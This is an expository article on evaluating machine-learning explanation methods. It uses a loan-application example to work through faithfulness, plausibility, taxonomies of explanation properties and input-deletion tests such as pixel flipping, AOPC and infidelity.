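# Functional Tests for Explanation Methods: Which Properties Can Be Tested and How the Evaluations Differ

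## Explanation methods and the properties they are judged by

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model gave its output. People need such accounts because they cannot understand a large model by inspecting it directly. ResNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s that is small by present standards, has about fifty million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018).

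Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Researchers often disagree about how to tell whether an explanation is good. One experimental approach is to change the input, the model or the explanation and check whether the response matches what a good explanation would predict.

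### One loan application, several explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) uses the example of Alice, who asks a bank for a mortgage. The bank's model is a function f whose input x consists of four facts about her, called features: income, credit score, education and age. Suppose f(x), the predicted probability that Alice will default, is 0.62, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.50. Alice is refused and wants to know why.

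In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must by law send a notice with the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The duty is still in force, although in 2025 the federal consumer-finance regulator withdrew its guidance on how it applies to complex algorithms.

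The most common form of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its importance to the output. Alice's might be +0.20 for credit score, +0.09 for income, +0.01 for education and −0.03 for age. These numbers add up to 0.27, the difference between the model's output for Alice (0.62) and its output for an approved applicant used as the reference (0.35). Baseline Shapley, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing these notices, divides such a difference among the features, but many other methods don't guarantee that the attributions add up to it. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the attribution is a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map.

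A rationale is a set of important features, here credit score and income, without attribution values. Researchers often make one by taking the top few entries of an attribution. A lender's notice, with its short list of reasons, has the same form.

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of Alice's application, records the model's output on each and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula holds only for applications close to hers. Other surrogates, such as decision trees, imitate the model on all inputs, though Gilpin and colleagues warn that a tree that closely follows a deep network can grow very large. People usually read LIME's formula as a feature attribution, with one weight per feature, so the forms of explanation overlap.

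Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but the paper adds that several different changes may help an applicant more than the single smallest one. For example, an applicant could learn that she would have got the loan with another $10,000 of income or with a master's degree. This tells her what to do next, which "your credit score was too low" does not. The advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when she reapplies.

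Three other forms are concept, example and text explanations. Concept explanations use ideas broader than a single feature, such as a visual pattern instead of single pixels or, in Alice's case, "unsteady earnings". Researchers look for these concepts in the model's internal layers. An example explanation shows other cases alongside hers, such as a typical defaulter or the past loans that most influenced the model in training. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, also puts counterfactuals in this group because a counterfactual is itself a possible input. Text explanations are sentences that the model, or a separate language model, writes about the decision.

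Alice needs a local explanation, which accounts for a single output. An official looking for bias in the bank's lending would prefer a global explanation, which describes the model as a whole.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose age had come out as by far the most important feature in Alice's attribution. Someone at the bank would find that odd, and there are two possible reasons for it. The model may really rely on age, perhaps because the loan records it was trained on are skewed, in which case the explanation is correct and the bank has found a serious fault. Or the model may be sound and the method may have misdescribed it. Nauta and colleagues, who credit the point to Gilpin's group, conclude that nobody can tell these cases apart by inspection.

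An explanation can look right even when both the model and the explanation method are flawed. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate this with two heatmaps for a photograph of a bird. In their scheme, a convincing heatmap can come from a good model and a good method, or from a flawed model and a flawed method that happen to produce a sensible picture together. An odd heatmap means that exactly one of the two has failed, although in practice two failures can also produce one. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), an unfaithful explanation may lead users to reject a system or to trust it without good reason.

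In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared saliency maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model or training data. Some of the images looked strikingly similar. A crisp outline of a bird in a saliency map might therefore have no connection to the classifier, even if a viewer takes it as evidence of what the classifier responds to.

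Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does, while plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need the explanation. They are most concerned about explanations that are highly plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a persuasive explanation for the model's real grounds.

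Better human performance with explanations doesn't show that the explanations reflect how the model decides, either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the explanations that highlight content words more, so they accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, even though the highlighted text played no part in the classifier's decisions.

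The terms for these properties vary. Nauta and colleagues call faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence", while *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that authors tend to use "fidelity" for surrogate models and "faithfulness" in more general contexts. The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility has been more stable than the terms. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, scores faithfulness and agreement with human annotations separately.

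### Three levels of evaluation

Much early evaluation relied on what Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) called "you'll know it when you see it". Their paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the more careful alternatives into three levels, a scheme researchers still use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations on experts doing real work. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with a model's help while a researcher records whether the explanations lead them to catch more errors. In lending, the experts might be lawyers deciding whether a bank has discriminated. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the results compared with a demanding baseline, which is how much the same experts gain from explanations written by other people. Such a study measures whether explanations serve their purpose, but it is slow and expensive.

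Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They may pick the better of two explanations, or work out what change would make the model give a different output. In forward simulation, they predict the model's output from the input and the explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a forward-simulation study with 200 people, who saw graphs of artificial time series with some stretches highlighted. Participants learned the right answer after each of twenty practice cases, then predicted a simulated AI's decisions on twenty more without feedback.

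Functionally grounded evaluation involves no human participants. The researcher formally defines a quality and computes a score from the definition. A simple example is the number of features in a surrogate's formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this approach most appropriate for kinds of model that human studies had already validated, and possibly for immature methods or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. Human studies also can't cover every explanation, because small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different ones.

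For usefulness, the levels can be read roughly as a ranking, with experts at the top and automatic scores as a cheaper substitute. Doshi-Velez and Kim were writing about interpretability, which they define as the ability to explain in terms a human can understand, and a score without humans can only be a proxy for that. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, this ranking does not hold for faithfulness. Doctors could not see whether a heatmap matches the workings of a network, however many were asked, but an experiment on the network might give at least some evidence.

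### Twelve properties

Nauta and colleagues compiled twelve properties of good explanations from earlier writing on the subject. They group them by whether they mainly concern the explanation's content, its presentation or its user.

| Property | Concerns | Plain definition |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness (faithfulness) | Content | The explanation is true to what the model does. |
| Completeness | Content | The explanation covers as much as possible of the model's reasoning or outputs. |
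| Consistency | Content | The same model and input receive the same explanation each time. |
| Continuity (stability) | Content | Similar inputs that the model treats alike receive similar explanations. |
| Contrastivity | Content | The explanation separates this outcome from others: why a refusal and not an approval. |
| Covariate complexity | Content | The features in the explanation mean something to people and combine in simple ways. |
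| Compactness | Presentation | The explanation is short and does not repeat itself. |
| Composition | Presentation | The format and organisation make the explanation clear. |
| Confidence | Presentation | The explanation includes a measure of certainty, about the model's output or about itself. |
| Context | User | The explanation suits the needs and expertise of the person who receives it. |
| Coherence (plausibility) | User | The explanation agrees with background knowledge and beliefs. |
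| Controllability | User | The user can correct the explanation or interact with it. |

Other researchers divide the properties differently. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, considered only properties with a mathematical formula and grouped them into four broad families. Three correspond roughly to faithfulness, stability and compactness. The fourth, homogeneity, is not in the table. It concerns whether explanations are equally good for different groups. A lender's notices would fail on it if they were faithful for men but misleading for women. The researchers also found the same property under the names robustness, stability and even fidelity.

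Dembinsky and colleagues settled on seven properties. They leave out controllability, composition, context and confidence, mostly because these can't be measured without users or because they describe how an explanation is presented. They merge correctness with completeness, arguing that an explanation that omits a decisive feature misrepresents the model just as one that includes an irrelevant feature does. They disagree with Nauta's group over consistency, which in the longer list also requires two models with identical outputs to receive identical explanations. They argue that the explanations may properly differ because two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

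A method can score perfectly on some properties and still be worthless. One that returns the same concept for every input is perfectly consistent, stable and compact, and a heatmap that highlights the whole photograph leaves nothing out. Which shortfalls matter depends on the reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who will act on the explanation and so needs a short list with no false entries, with a scientist studying proteins, who would rather sort through false leads than miss a real one. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, goes further and argues that no one can meaningfully assess an explanation before stating its purpose and the properties it must have.

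### What counts as a functional test

A functional test changes an input, a model or an explanation and checks whether the response matches what the property predicts. Alice's original attribution assigns +0.20 to credit score and +0.09 to income. If it is faithful, replacing her credit score with the reference applicant's should lower the predicted risk, and by more than replacing her income does. The tester makes each swap separately and runs the model. If the risk drops from 0.62 to 0.44 with the new credit score and to 0.55 with the new income, the attribution passes. If it drops only to 0.61 with the new credit score but to 0.45 with the new income, that is evidence against the attribution. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model's output may barely change when one feature is replaced if another carries much the same information.

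The test works because the attribution amounts to a claim about the model, which the tester can check against the model's behaviour. Other properties can be tested similarly, with other changes. To test stability, the tester changes Alice's income by a few dollars, confirms that the output hardly moves and checks that the attribution hardly moves either. The tester can also replace the model's learned parameters with random numbers, which should change the explanation if the method is faithful. In some models the explanation is itself a step in the computation, so the tester can scramble it and see whether the output changes.

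Functionally grounded evaluation is a much wider class than functional testing, since it includes anything a researcher can score without human participants. Counting the features in a rationale is a measurement rather than a functional test, because the researcher changes nothing and predicts no response. The same is true of timing a method, or counting how often a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on past applications. The agreement count becomes a functional test only when the tester alters those applications to see whether the two still agree.

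Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the evaluations in 362 publications into 41 groups. Thirteen groups examine only the explanation and the input, and another thirteen also observe the model, but none of these 26 requires a change to the input or the model. Seven groups change the input and six change the model. The last two rely on specially prepared data or models. One of these, the largest of the 41 with 119 sources, includes both functional tests and measures of plausibility. One functional test is to plant a known pattern in artificial data, train a model on it and check whether the explanation picks out the pattern. Comparing a heatmap with the regions that people have marked as important measures plausibility, because the model may be using something else.

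## What makes a property testable

A functional test needs four things. The explanation must amount to a definite claim about the model. The tester must be able to change something the claim bears on. The change must lead to a response the tester can observe. The tester also needs a rule, preferably fixed in advance, for deciding which responses count as a pass.

Many published evaluations have no such rule. Nauta and colleagues found that one in three papers introducing an explanation method offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked convincing. An author who picks out good examples hasn't said what a bad result would look like. Nauta's group quotes Leavitt and Morcos, who call for "clear, specific, testable and falsifiable hypotheses" that separate the evaluation of the explanation method from that of the model.

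### A property that meets all four requirements

A tester can read claims about order, direction and size into Alice's attribution. The order claim is that credit score (+0.20) matters more than income (+0.09). The direction claim is that giving Alice the reference applicant's age would raise her predicted risk, because age has a negative value (−0.03). The size claim is that giving her the reference applicant's credit score would lower the risk by exactly 0.20.

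Whether an explanation passes can depend on which claim is tested. In the earlier example of a pass, the credit-score swap lowered the risk by 0.18 and the income swap by 0.07, so the claim about order passes, but the claim about size is off by 0.02 both times. If the bank used Baseline Shapley, that gap is not an error, because the method's +0.20 is an average effect over all 24 orders of swapping the four features one at a time, and a single swap can differ from the average. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness in general leaves such choices open, and whoever runs the test has to justify them for the setting.

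The second requirement is something the tester can change, here Alice's recorded credit score. Changing it produces an application nobody submitted, so the tester must be able to run the model on such applications. The bank's staff can do this and an auditor might be allowed to, but Alice can't, so the same property may be testable for one person and not for another. Shanklin's group adds that the tester may not use the model's scores to choose the changes, beyond any reference information declared beforehand. Otherwise, a tester could search for changes that favour the attribution.

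The response is the predicted probability of default. A tester who saw only the bank's decisions would learn much less. After the income swap, Alice's predicted probability is 0.55, still above the bank's limit of 0.50, so the bank would refuse her again and income would seem to have no effect.

A test with two swaps can define a pass by a simple comparison, but a test with many swaps also needs a way to combine the results. Most of the faithfulness measures that Shanklin's group examined average the results, but some correlate the predicted changes with the observed ones. Doubling every number in an attribution would leave its correlation unchanged but increase its average error.

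Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. They suggest comparing the score with that of a naive or random explanation, since we usually know whether a higher or lower score is better. This standard is low, but an explanation can fail it. Alice's attribution, for example, would pass if it predicted the effects of the swaps better than four random numbers did.

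Shanklin's group also requires that the assessment depend on the model's scores, and that either the assessment or the choice of comparisons depend on the explanation. The first condition rules out the number of features in a rationale as a measure of faithfulness, because that number would be the same whatever the model did. The second rules out any quantity that is the same for every explanation.

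### A property that does not

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the notice is relevant to Alice in particular, the property that Nauta's group calls context. She may want to know what to change before she reapplies, or she may suspect a mistake in her credit file. The bank can turn relevance into a fairly definite claim, such as "this notice helps Alice choose a useful next step", and it can change something by giving her a different notice. But it can't observe the response by running the model, because the notice affects Alice, and the model's output is 0.62 whichever notice she reads.

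The missing requirement is therefore the observable response, which the bank can get only by involving people. It could give different notices to applicants like Alice and record which applicants choose a step that would get the loan approved. This would be a good test, but a computer could not run it alone.

A researcher can try to write down in advance what applicants need. Dembinsky's group lists seven sources for scores of "actionability", or whether a person could act on an explanation. A simple version would count how many of the suggested changes are possible. Alice, for example, can raise her income but can't become younger. Such a score can catch absurd advice, but it relies on the researcher's idea of a typical applicant, and Alice may be unable to earn more this year.

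### Five ways to settle whether a method has a property

The same questions help sort the other properties. The table covers the twelve from Nauta et al. and some formal and practical ones. An asterisk marks a property that falls in two groups, usually because it has two parts.

| Group | What the researcher does | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by effects | Changes something and checks the response | Faithfulness (correctness); completeness; stability (continuity); consistency\*; contrastivity\*; accuracy of stated confidence\*; formal axioms\* |
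| Measured from the explanation alone | Counts or compares, without running the model | Compactness; number of features combined (covariate complexity)\*; overlap with stored human annotations (coherence)\* |
| Proved from the method's definition | Derives the property from the formula or algorithm | Formal axioms, such as attributions that add up to the difference in output\*; consistency of a method with no random step\* |
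| Read off the method's specification | Looks up how the method works and what it returns | Which models it works on; what access it needs; local or global scope; built-in contrast\*; format (composition)\*; whether it states a confidence\* |
| Tested only with people | Observes or questions users | Relevance to a user (context); controllability; clarity of the format (composition)\*; whether features mean something to people (covariate complexity)\*; agreement with a user's own beliefs (coherence)\* |

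Consistency can be proved for some explanation methods but has to be tested for others. A method with no random step returns the same explanation each time by construction, so it doesn't need a test. LIME builds its altered copies of Alice's application at random, so the tester has to run it several times and compare the results. This is a borderline functional test, because the tester changes only the random numbers and leaves the input and the model alone.

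Proof is also the natural way to show that a method satisfies an axiom, a formal rule that the method should obey. The formula for Baseline Shapley guarantees that the attributions add up correctly for every possible applicant. A tester can still check the sum for Alice, because this can reveal a mistake in the bank's code.

Some methods are contrastive by design. A counterfactual, for example, always compares the actual case with another one, so its description is enough to establish the property. For other methods, Canha (2022), in *Building a Benchmark Framework for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, adapts a test from Nauta's group that alters the input slightly until the model's prediction flips, then checks that the explanation changes as well. Similarly, a method's specification shows whether it reports how certain it is, but only a check against many cases can show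 whether explanations marked "90% certain" are right about nine times in ten.

The specification also shows two practical properties of a method, portability and translucency. These terms come from DFKI's *Categorization Scheme*, the website that accompanies the review by Dembinsky's group. Portability is the range of models a method can explain, and translucency is whether the method needs access to a model's internals. LIME needs only outputs, so it works on almost any model. Dembinsky's group values portability but found no metric for it, and treats it as a description of the method rather than something to score on individual explanations. Speed doesn't fit any row of the table well, because researchers measure it by timing the method, which requires neither a prediction about the model nor a look at the explanation.

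### The five levels of the VXAI review

Dembinsky and colleagues sort evaluations by how deeply the evaluator has to intervene. For their review, VXAI, they went through 1,459 papers and kept 362, which contained more than 400 metrics. They gave each of their 41 groups of metrics one of five levels of intervention.

At Level I, the evaluator looks only at the explanation and the input. For example, the evaluator could count the reasons in Alice's notice even after the bank had deleted the model. Explanation size is the most common measure at this level, with 51 sources.

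At Level II, the evaluator also observes the model's outputs or internal activity, without altering them. For example, an auditor might compare a surrogate's outputs with the bank model's on past applications.

Level III involves changing the input and watching either the prediction or the explanation. The credit-score swap and the stability test that changes Alice's income by a few dollars are both at this level. The most common approach, with 75 sources, uses the explanation to decide which features to alter.

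At Level IV, the evaluator changes the model itself, for instance by retraining it or replacing its learned parameters with random numbers.

Level V requires specially prepared data or models, so that the evaluator knows the right answer beforehand. The bank could build a lending model that uses only income, then check whether the explanation method attributes the model's predictions entirely to income.

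The first three levels concern an explanation in its original setting, while the last two concern the method more generally. A method's failure on a model with random parameters is a reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show what is wrong with Alice's notice. Dembinsky's group therefore considers the higher levels more useful to researchers assessing a method than to a company with one fixed system.

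The levels also show which properties require an experiment. Every metric for stability is at Level III or IV, as expected, since stability is about what happens when something changes. The metrics for consistency, speed and coverage (whether the method returns an explanation for every case) are all at Levels I and II, as are almost all of those for compactness and plausibility. Faithfulness appears at every level and has the most metrics, with 18 groups addressing it directly and three more in part. The reviewers warn against reading much into such counts, since one good measure may capture a property better than several weak ones.

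The review's levels record how much the evaluator must intervene, which is useful for planning an evaluation, but they don't record whether the result could count against a claim. Suppose a counterfactual tells Alice that another $10,000 of income would have got her the loan. The evaluator enters the higher income and checks whether the model approves her. This check meets all four requirements for a functional test, yet the review places such checks, with 18 sources, at Level II. The explanation already contains the changed input, so the evaluator only has to observe the model's answer.

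### Why the review leaves out four properties

VXAI includes seven properties: faithfulness, stability, consistency, compactness, plausibility, coverage and efficiency, which combines speed with portability. Dembinsky and colleagues give separate reasons for leaving out four properties from the longer list.

They exclude controllability partly because it belongs to the presentation and not necessarily to the explanation. For example, the same attribution might appear in a printed letter or on a screen where Alice can try out other incomes. They also note that Nauta's group offers only measurements of controllability that involve users. They exclude composition because it describes an explanation's format, which they don't consider measurable.

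They say context overlaps with plausibility but focuses on the needs of specific users. They call it very subjective and say no proxy can measure it.

They object to confidence for a different reason. They regard a certainty score as information added to an explanation, not a quality every explanation should have. The score is itself a kind of explanation, so an evaluator should judge it by the same seven properties.

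The reviewers exclude these properties for different reasons. Context produces no response that a computer can observe. An evaluator could test confidence by comparing stated certainty with actual results, but the reviewers leave it out because of how they define an explanation. They keep plausibility, although they accept that human interpretation ultimately shapes it, because an evaluator can compare a heatmap with regions that people marked earlier. There is no comparable record of what Alice needs. The reviewers seem to require that a property belong to the explanation itself and be measurable automatically, at least by proxy.

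Canha's thesis starts from a similar point but reaches a different result. It reduces 60 evaluation properties from the literature to ten, using only measures that need no user study. The ten include interactivity and structure, which are close to the controllability and composition that VXAI leaves out. Canha could keep them by allowing qualitative assessments, so an evaluator can check whether a method offers any interaction without scoring it. The assessment of fidelity also starts with the method's design, by checking whether it relies on a surrogate, which Canha treats as reducing fidelity in itself. Reliance on a surrogate is a reasonable warning sign, but an evaluator has to compare the surrogate with the model to find out how closely it follows it.

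### Where evaluation without people stops

Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, consider far fewer properties testable without people. They write for researchers who model how students learn, and they conclude that stability is "perhaps the only criterion" that such evaluation can handle effectively. In their framework, a useful explanation has to be both intelligible and faithful. It must be plausible to be intelligible, and stable to be faithful.

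They accept that a count of features can be a rough proxy for intelligibility, but object that it doesn't reflect the needs of any actual teacher or student, so results based on it may not hold outside the laboratory. They also think evaluation without people makes it hard to claim anything about faithfulness.

Pinto and Paquette test faithfulness with human participants. Their example is a neural network that detects when students are "gaming the system" in an algebra program, for instance by guessing until an answer works. Participants see a grid showing which of 24 features were present in each of five consecutive student actions, beside the patterns that the network has learned to detect. They predict whether the network will flag the student, and in another task they pick the one change that would reverse its output. Pinto and Paquette argue that people could not predict accurately from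 an unfaithful explanation, so the share of correct answers measures faithfulness and intelligibility together.

This works fairly well for their network, because the network uses the displayed patterns to compute its output. A participant who matches a pattern to the grid is doing by hand roughly what the network does. The argument is much weaker for an attribution like Alice's, which a separate method produces afterwards. Many people would guess that a bank refuses an applicant with a poor credit score, whatever the attribution showed. Wrong predictions are ambiguous too, since the explanation may be false or the participants may have misread it.

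Nauta and colleagues cite researchers who argue that user studies favour simple explanations close to what participants already expect, and so penalise methods that reflect the network more accurately. If the bank's model used Alice's age in a strange way, a faithful attribution might do badly in such a study because it would not match what participants expect.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as evaluation without people. Pinto and Paquette mention two proxies, the sparsity of a model and the simplicity of an explanation, and they are right that neither bears on faithfulness. Swapping Alice's credit score does test faithfulness, and it needs no participants. Dembinsky and colleagues consider an automatic score a valid evaluation if it tracks a property, even if only as a proxy, but they don't think such scores can replace studies of whether explanations help people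 in practice. Pinto and Paquette also want the evaluation to show that an explanation works for its intended users.

*A Functionally-Grounded Benchmark Framework for XAI Methods* (2025), a survey whose forerunner was Canha's thesis, classifies properties by the source of the evidence. Human-centred properties rely on studies with the people who receive explanations, while functionally grounded properties have quantitative metrics that don't depend on those people. The survey formally defines the properties and applies its framework to LIME and SHAP, another widely used attribution method. On this view, a valid test needs an agreed definition and a reproducible score. These criteria determine whether a test needs human participants, but not whether its score measures the property it is named after.

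Other counts vary widely. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) cites a list of twelve qualities, six of which can be evaluated without people. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) identify twenty criteria for tabular data alone in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*. The counts differ partly because one author may treat as a single property what another divides into several.

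Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, divide evaluations more helpfully by whether they concern the information in an explanation, the understanding it produces, or a wider goal such as justified trust or better joint performance by people and machines. They found participant-free methods for evaluating information and understanding, although those for understanding were mostly crude measures such as model size. They found none for the wider goals. They note that their examples were not a representative sample, but we would expect this gap from the four requirements, because trust and joint performance are human responses.

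On this division, the two camps are mostly concerned with different properties, and faithfulness is the main one that both claim. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) calls it fidelity and classes it as purely machine-centred. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of attribution methods in high-stakes settings, uses "fidelity" for how accurately attributions reconstruct a prediction, and assesses "faithfulness" by whether an explanation helps or hinders an analyst's decisions. The latter is worth measuring, but it is usefulness, and Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example shows how much usefulness and faithfulness can differ.

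## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Replacing Alice's credit score with the reference applicant's is the simplest of a family of faithfulness tests. In each test, the tester replaces some features with baseline values to simulate their absence, runs the model again, and compares the output with what the explanation predicts. For Alice, the baseline values are the reference applicant's. For a photograph, they are often black or blurred pixels, and for text, a blank symbol in place of a word.

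Let f(x) be the model's output for the decision in question, here Alice's predicted risk of 0.62. For any set of features S, let x∖S be the input after the tester has replaced the features in S with baseline values. The drop in output is

Δ(S) = f(x) − f(x∖S)

and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. All the tests below use these quantities. They differ in which sets the tester removes and how the tester scores the drops.

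### The tests, step by step

In **single-feature deletion**, the tester replaces one feature at a time, records Δ for each, and checks whether features with higher attributions cause bigger drops. Alice's attribution has already passed for credit score and income, and it passes for all four features if the drops for education and age are 0.01 and −0.03. This test can miss a feature's importance when other features carry the same information, which is one reason to remove features cumulatively instead.

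**Incremental deletion**, also known as pixel flipping. The tester sorts the features from highest to lowest attribution and replaces the first, then the second as well, and so on until none of the original input is left. Let Tₖ be the top k features. The deletion curve plots f(x∖Tₖ) against the share of features replaced, and a small area under it is good. The claim is that removing features in this order destroys the output as fast as possible. Suppose Alice's risk goes from 0.62 to 0.44, 0.33, 0.32 and finally 0.35, the reference applicant's own risk:

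```
Predicted risk
0.62 |  o
0.59 |
0.56 |
0.53 |
0.50 |
0.47 |
0.44 |              o
0.41 |
0.38 |
0.35 |                                                  o
0.32 |                          o           o
     +------------------------------------------------------
      none       credit      income     education      age
             (each label adds one more replaced feature)
```

The area consists of four strips, each a quarter wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

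¼ × (0.530 + 0.385 + 0.325 + 0.335) = 0.394

A photograph has too many pixels to remove one at a time, so testers usually remove them in groups. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), for example, divides each image into 196 patches and blanks them one by one.

The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of baseline values and restores the original features, most important first. If the ranking is faithful, a few top features should be enough to restore the output, so a larger area under the curve is better. Alice's curve runs 0.35, 0.57, 0.64, 0.65, 0.62, with an area of 0.586. When insertion and deletion use the same baseline, the insertion curve is the deletion curve for the reversed ranking, read from right to left. In practice the two tests often use different baselines, such as black pixels for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

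**Area over the perturbation curve.** This score averages the drops along the deletion path:

AOPC = [Δ(T₀) + Δ(T₁) + … + Δ(T_d)] / (d + 1)

where d is the number of features. Alice's is (0 + 0.18 + 0.29 + 0.30 + 0.27) / 5 = 0.208. The claim is the same as for deletion, but higher is now better, and because the score counts drops from the starting output, it doesn't penalise inputs on which the model was confident to begin with.

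**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** These two tests take a rationale R, and researchers use them mostly on text:

COMP(R) = Δ(R)  
SUFF(R) = Δ(all features outside R)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the model depended on what is in R, so a big drop is good. Sufficiency tests whether R alone supports the output, so a small drop is good. If R is credit score and income, Alice's comprehensiveness is 0.29 and her sufficiency is −0.02. The negative score means the risk rises slightly, to 0.64, when only those two features are left. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each metric over several rationale sizes, keeping 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words for sufficiency and removing those shares for comprehensiveness.

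**Faithfulness correlation.** The tester draws random sets of equal size and adds up the attributions in each:

FC = correlation, across the sets S, between Σφᵢ (for i in S) and Δ(S)

The claim is that changing a set of features lowers the model's output in proportion to the set's total attribution. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random sets, each covering about 5% of an image's colour values. Alice has only six possible pairs of features, and across them the correlation between the drop in output and total attribution is 0.996.

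**Infidelity** makes a stricter claim, that the attributions predict the actual size of each drop:

INFD = average, across the sets S, of [Σφᵢ − Δ(S)]²

A lower score is better. Across Alice's six pairs, the score is 0.0003. Doubling all her attributions would raise it about a hundredfold, to 0.032, without changing the correlation. In Shanklin and colleagues' general form, the tester may add any disturbance to the input, including slight noise, and φᵢ then means the effect per unit of change.

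### Comparing the score with a random ranking

An area of 0.394 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Alice's deletion curve starts at 0.62 and ends at 0.35 whatever the explanation, so even a useless ranking gets a moderate score. The area averages 0.493 over all 24 orders of her four features, so her attribution is clearly better than chance. No order gives a lower area in this example.

For another applicant, 0.394 could be an average result. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne) illustrates this with two images whose explanations have the same pixel-flipping score. One explanation scores better than most possible rankings of its image's pixels, while the other is only average for its image. The usual remedy is to subtract the score of a random ranking, but a single random ranking may be unusually good or bad, and averaging many takes time.

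Eiras-Franco and colleagues instead subtract the score of the same ranking in reverse. For Alice's deletion curve, the reversed ranking has an area of 0.586, so the gap is 0.192. To check this shortcut, they scored every possible ranking in two small datasets, including one with ten features (3,628,800 rankings). In that dataset, the gap and the original score put 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order. Matching this by subtracting the scores of random rankings took more than six random rankings.

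Hase and colleagues used a stronger baseline, random search, which tries many random rationales and keeps the one with the best score. They gave each method a similar amount of compute, typically 1,000 passes through the model. LIME did worse than random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 percentage points, but often did better on comprehensiveness.

### The out-of-distribution objection

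Replacing features can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike any the model learned from. If the tester changes Alice's age but not her education, the result might be a nineteen-year-old with a doctorate. A photograph full of black squares is even less like the training data. When the output drops on such an input, the cause may be that the input is unusual, not that the feature is missing.

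There is good evidence that this happens with images. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) show that a classifier's confidence fluctuates as pixels are blacked out, and suggest that the network may mistake the black areas for another object. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) found that scattered noise disturbs predictions more than careful changes to a detailed region. An attribution with its top pixels scattered across the image could therefore get a good deletion score without finding what the model used. To expose this flaw, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included a random-noise ranking in its comparison. It concluded that both the information in the removed pixels and their isolation contribute to the drop.

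Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection, that the tester can't tell which of the two causes produced the drop, is too weak. They point out that for one particular trained model, there is no doubt that the output changed because the features changed. A model trained on inputs like the altered one would be a different model.

Hase's group bases its own objection on what people take an explanation to mean. People expect a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output depends heavily on other things, such as the random numbers from which training started. The group gives the example of a language model that has learned from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To test a word's importance, the tester replaces it with a mask symbol. Every test input is then the same lone symbol, which never occurred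 in training, so the model's output for it is largely due to chance, and this output affects every score.

This is an extreme case. The problem should be much smaller for Alice, because her altered applications mix the values of two ordinary people. The problem is most serious for images and text, where most of these tests are used.

### Using other baseline values

One response is to look for a better baseline. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using 11 baselines that included noise, single colours and shuffled pixels. How the methods ranked on the deletion test depended heavily on the baseline.

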